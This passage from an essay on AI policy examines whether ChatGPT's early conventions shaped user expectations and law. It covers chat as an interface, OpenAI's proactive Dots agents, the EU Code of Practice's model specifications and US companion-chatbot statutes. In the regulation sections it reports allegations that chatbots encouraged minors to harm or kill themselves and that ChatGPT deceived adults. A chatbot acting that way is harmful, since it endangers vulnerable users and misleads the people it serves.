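### Do expectations carry over to another assistant?

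Users' attachment to GPT-4o was to a single model, but for ChatGPT to have set lasting norms, people must carry their expectations to other companies' products. An experiment run with OpenAI gives some reason to think that experience with one model can change what people want from AI in general. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* reports that 981 people talked with GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days, some about personal matters and others about impersonal or open-ended topics. Before and after the 28 days, they said whether they would rather discuss a personal issue with a human or an AI.

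In the group with personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3 percent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 percent. Impersonal conversations barely changed either preference. The question was about AI in general, so participants may have carried their experience of ChatGPT over to other assistants. But they were not given another assistant to try, and what people say they prefer may differ from what they do. The experiment also did not measure participants' views on how an assistant should refuse, hedge or discuss politics.

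A direct test could use one model with two sets of instructions. The cautious version would decline with a stock apology, add disclaimers and avoid taking sides. The forthcoming version would answer within limits and rarely hedge. Participants would use one version, chosen at random, for a month. Then half would get the cautious version and half the forthcoming one, all under a new name, and everyone would rate the answers they received. The new name would keep loyalty to a familiar product from affecting the ratings.

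Write CF for the average rating from people who began with the cautious version and then got the forthcoming one, and name the other three groups in the same way. The effect of first experience on preferences is

(CC − CF) − (FC − FF).

Suppose people who began with the cautious version rate both versions at 7 out of 10, while those who began with the forthcoming one rate the cautious version at 5 and the forthcoming one at 8. The effect is (7 − 7) − (5 − 8) = 3, which would mean that people had learned what to expect from whichever version they met first. If both groups preferred the forthcoming version by the same amount, the effect would be zero. Ratings over several more weeks would show whether any effect faded, as we would expect if competition erases the influence of early choices.

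It may be too late to run this test on beginners. Zhu and colleagues warn that as AI spreads, researchers will no longer find participants without habits from earlier assistants. Researchers could instead give the two versions opposite habits that no popular assistant has had. For example, one version could open each reply with an estimate of its confidence, while the other never does. That could establish whether first impressions of an assistant carry over, but not how much of today's demand comes from ChatGPT in particular.

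### Chat as the expected form of AI

People may also have learned from ChatGPT that using AI means having a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with earlier specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. People who know the subject use each of these programs for one job, without having to chat with it. By late 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users, who could type almost any task into the same kind of text box.

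Ghosh and colleagues regard chat as a choice with drawbacks, not the natural form of the technology. A search engine shows several sources that a reader can compare, while a chatbot usually gives a single answer and leaves out other perspectives. Its conversational manner also encourages trust, and users have to know how to press it for another view. If these criticisms are right, chat did not become standard simply because it served people best.

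But a chat window had advantages that did not depend on ChatGPT. People already know how to hold a conversation, so they need no manual, and the format suits a model that produces text. Google had already built its own conversational model, so chat would probably have become a common way to use AI even if OpenAI had released something else, although ChatGPT may have made it standard sooner and for more purposes.

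OpenAI has been moving away from part of the format. In September 2025 it previewed Pulse, which did research overnight and gave users a personalized update in the morning (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse for Pro users, bringing proactive updates*, 2025). In July 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project. OpenAI says the agent takes ChatGPT "beyond answering questions" (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026).

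Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, continue working when the user is away. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advertises that they help "before you ask". In one example, a Dot finds, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. It checks the store's policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

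The early ChatGPT led people to expect that they would talk to an assistant in ordinary language and that it would wait for them to speak first. Users still talk to a Dot in ordinary language. They can type to it in ChatGPT or the workplace program Slack, call it, or in some cases text it from a phone. But a Dot doesn't wait for the user to speak first. OpenAI now charges for it, so the company evidently doesn't believe that customers are too used to the old arrangement to accept a new one.

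It is too early to know whether most people will want personal agents like OpenAI's Dots. Dots reached the Plus plan only on 2 December 2026, and OpenAI had no date for free accounts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. By iAfrica's figures, roughly nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users do not pay, and for them an assistant still mainly answers when prompted.

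Dots may also be harder to leave than a chat window. They store their owners' preferences, and Engadget reports that users cannot delete individual memories, only the whole Dot. A person who switches to another company's agent may have to teach it months of preferences again. That effort is much more like a typist's investment in learning a keyboard than like a habit of writing "please". It would tie people to OpenAI's product, but other companies' agents could still behave differently.

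## Regulation: which assistant conventions became law

When users complained about preachy refusals or missed an old persona, OpenAI could respond with a new model, but it cannot change a law that way. If legislators wrote ChatGPT's early behavior into their rules, that behavior could persist long after users and companies stopped caring about it. To count as evidence of this, a rule should describe something ChatGPT already did and rest on an idea that regulators did not have before November 2022.

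### Model specifications in the European Union

The rule that fits best comes from the EU, whose AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code to show developers one way of meeting those duties, and the European Commission published it as *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025.

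The code's third chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, deals with the most advanced models. A company that signs it commits to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. Under Measure 7.1, the report has to contain a model specification, a written account of how the developer means the model to behave. It must do four things:

- State the principles that the model should follow.
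- Explain which principles and instructions take priority over others.
- List the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.
- Provide the system prompt.

Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, writes that the code "formalizes" a practice of AI developers, and gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution as examples. The practice now matters even to companies that don't sign the code, because the Commission expects them to explain how they comply with the Act by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's.

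Here regulators did adopt a practice that leading companies already followed, but it did not come with ChatGPT. OpenAI published part of its rater guidelines only in February 2023, and Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that May, a year before OpenAI's first Model Spec. The code also calls for system prompts, and on that point OpenAI has to follow its competitors. When Chan wrote in March 2026, Anthropic provided the system prompts for its own apps and xAI provided several of Grok's, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had provided none.

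The code prescribes the form of a specification but leaves nearly all the content to the developer, including which topics a model should refuse and whether honesty outranks obedience. MacAskill and Davidson's obedient assistant and their ethical one could both comply if their developers documented them properly.

Chan narrows the requirement further, arguing that the specification has to cover only behavior that could significantly affect large-scale risks, because the AI Office needs it to judge whether a company's safeguards match the risks of its model. A rule against helping people obtain biological weapons should therefore make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to settle in writing only the conflicts between principles that matter for serious risks, such as the conflict between honesty and withholding dangerous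 information. Settling every conflict would be a much larger task, since OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, which form more than 435 pairs. (Chan's figure of more than 800 seems to count each pair twice.)

On this reading, the code would barely cover disclaimers or an assistant's favorite phrases. It might apply to politics indirectly, since Chan suggests that Grok's instruction to take a nonpartisan view could help prevent manipulation.

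One item, the list of topics to refuse, does reflect early assistants, because it suits a model that either complies or declines. OpenAI began to move away from that approach with GPT-5, a month after the code came out. The list doesn't prevent developers from using safe completion, since they can describe partial answers among their principles.

The commitment covers only models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

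The public may never see the results, because a company can send its report to the AI Office through a secure channel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers to demand information or recall a model were due to begin only on 2 August 2026.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Many laws now require companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The early ChatGPT constantly reminded people that it was a language model, but legal disclosure requirements predate it. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, California passed a law that prohibits using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Clear disclosure protects the bot's operator from liability. In April 2021, the European Commission's first proposal for the AI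 Act required developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The final Act kept this duty as Article 50.

The newer American laws belong to the same tradition, and most require less disclosure than ChatGPT provided voluntarily. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, an overview from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how they differ. Maine requires a disclosure only if a reasonable consumer might think that a person is replying. Utah requires one in ordinary consumer dealings only when somebody clearly asks. A company can usually comply with a notice on the screen, so the assistant doesn't have to say "as an AI language model".

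New York came closer to requiring chatbots to describe themselves in a particular way. A bill in the New York State Senate would have made companion chatbots state, in capital letters of at least 16-point type, that they were computer programs "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* nevertheless describes the dropped wording as part of the law.

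Disclosure is therefore the clearest counterexample to the claim about ChatGPT. Legislators on two continents thought of it first, out of concern about deception in general.

### Rules that followed harm

New York's notice requirement is part of a group of laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) traces these laws to several cases in which chatbots allegedly encouraged children and teenagers to harm or kill themselves. Parents sued, and some testified before state legislatures and the US Senate.

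New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October, followed on 1 January 2026. ChatGPT was not the model for either law. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers marketed as companions. Replika dates from 2017, and Character.ai opened to the public about two months before ChatGPT.

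New York's law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The ChatGPT of 2022 remembered nothing from one conversation to the next, so the law would not have covered it. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) uses a looser definition, covering systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that this leaves makers of general-purpose assistants unsure whether the law applies to them.

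Both states passed stricter laws for minors in 2026. California's is SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, and its text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The table compares the four laws.

| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | November 2025 | January 2026 | Most duties in July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Protects | All users | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
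| Notice that it is an AI | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with a reminder every three hours | Periodic reminders during long sessions | No new notice, but a ban on seeming human |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect warning signs and refer the user to crisis services | Publish a protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users | Refer the child, and in an emergency alert a parent or offer a direct link to a helpline | Ban on content that promotes or facilitates either |
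| Penalties | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation; families can also sue | Up to $25,000 per violation |

Ten other states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states required disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

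Assistants have long advised people to see a professional, and the laws' crisis protocols turn that advice into a procedure that others can check. From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report every year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more if a user shows severe or repeated signs of crisis.

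Other duties had no counterpart in the assistants of 2022. Adam's Law limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and later submit to independent audits. OpenAI did not add break reminders to ChatGPT until August 2025 or parental controls until September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 243, so the company and the legislature were reacting to the same harms at about the same time.

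The laws also treat professional advice differently than the early assistants did. Several states prohibit chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, and Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's prohibition extends to dietitians and attorneys. These prohibitions don't bring back the medical disclaimer, because an assistant can avoid claiming to be a doctor without ever mentioning that it isn't one.

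### New York's law and the persona of 2022

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is the statute that most closely matches early ChatGPT. It applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that the same wording in an earlier version covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. AFP's *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) lists ChatGPT among the products the law covers.

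The bill text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors. With a user under 18, an assistant may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
- present anything as its personal opinion;
- flatter the user;
- use personal or health information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

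In early 2023, ChatGPT came close to meeting this standard because it said it had no opinions, constantly described itself and had no memory. Someone reading the text of the law alone might conclude that New York had written the first assistant's persona into its statutes.

The law's history points to another explanation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, said legislators had to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames his suicide on ChatGPT. The family's lawsuit concerns GPT-4o, the model whose warmth inspired the campaign to save it. The other sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, worked on the bill with the state attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and drew on research about AI companions, according to the New York State Senate.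 New York is therefore prohibiting for minors much of what OpenAI added after 2022. The result resembles early ChatGPT because early ChatGPT did not yet have those features.

The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have stopped chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves, even in a stock apology. No popular assistant had ever gone that far. The later text drops the rule, so assistants can still speak in the first person. That convention may have survived because people were used to it, though ELIZA and Siri had made it familiar long before ChatGPT.

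These rules for children could also affect adults. New York lets a company offer the prohibited features only after it uses an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor. California lets companies either determine users' ages or apply its protections for children to everyone. An adult who declines an age check may then get the restricted assistant, and if many people decline, it could become the version most users know.

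### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy had already forced OpenAI to ask users about their age in 2023. On 30 March, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did nothing to check users' ages, and that ChatGPT could give false information about real people. OpenAI responded by blocking the service in Italy.

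In April the authority set out what OpenAI would have to change, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI explained which data it used for training and gave people across Europe a form to object to this use. Italian users had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

In this case, the regulator influenced the first mover. The authority applied EU data protection law, which had been in force since 2018, and did not treat ChatGPT's existing practice as a standard. Its order had little effect on conversational conventions. It did not address how ChatGPT refused requests, handled politics or described itself, because in 2023 the authority could only enforce data protection law.

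OpenAI's solution, a button for users to confirm that they were adults, was enough to reopen ChatGPT in Italy, but it did not become a lasting standard either. From January 2027, New York's 2026 law will let companies rely on users' own statements about their age only when users say they are minors.

### How firmly law can fix a convention

A law can hold a convention in place more firmly than habit because no company can abandon it alone. OpenAI stopped using medical disclaimers by its own decision, but a company that drops a legally required notice risks fines and lawsuits. Companies also can't easily recover the money they spend on systems for checking ages and passing audits. Once they have spent it, the largest companies may have little reason to campaign for repeal, since the same costs discourage new competitors.

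Legislatures can also copy one another. New York required a reminder every three hours, and California, Washington and Connecticut then used the same interval. Three hours is an arbitrary choice for a chatbot, so the shared interval suggests copying, as the 20-dollar subscription did. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot also shares the phrase "adaptive, human-like responses" with California's. Each state that adopts familiar wording makes compliance a little cheaper and gives the next state a reason to use it too, as in Arthur's model, where each adoption encourages the next. If this becomes a lasting standard, New York's legislature will have been the first mover rather than OpenAI.

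So far, though, these laws have changed almost as fast as the assistants. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but most of its requirements start six months later. Apparently, the reminder requirement will last exactly one year and nothing will replace it until July.

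Rejected ideas can return just as quickly. California removed independent audits from SB 243 before passing it, then required them in Adam's Law. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. He feared the bill could amount to a total ban. Connecticut has since enacted a similar test of what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing.

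Some rules include provisions for their own revision or expiry. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code asked for a review about every two years. Signatories generally have to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months if the model has changed, and include a log of what they altered and why. The code therefore requires developers to keep their specifications current. A sunset clause, such as the one in the US memorandum on political neutrality, ends a rule by default, but legislators can postpone the date. Utah's 2024 law on AI disclosure was due to expire in 2025, but the legislature extended it to 2027.

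Differences between jurisdictions also weaken lock-in. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the other states with companion laws require signs of a continuing relationship. Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human with any user, while several other states bar it only with minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and describes the result as increasingly fragmented. A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, which would spread one state's choice across the country, or give users in each state a different assistant.

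Congress could replace many of these rules with a single federal law. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), it has done little so far, but President Trump has warned the states not to regulate AI. The states have also begun to act through the courts. In October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.
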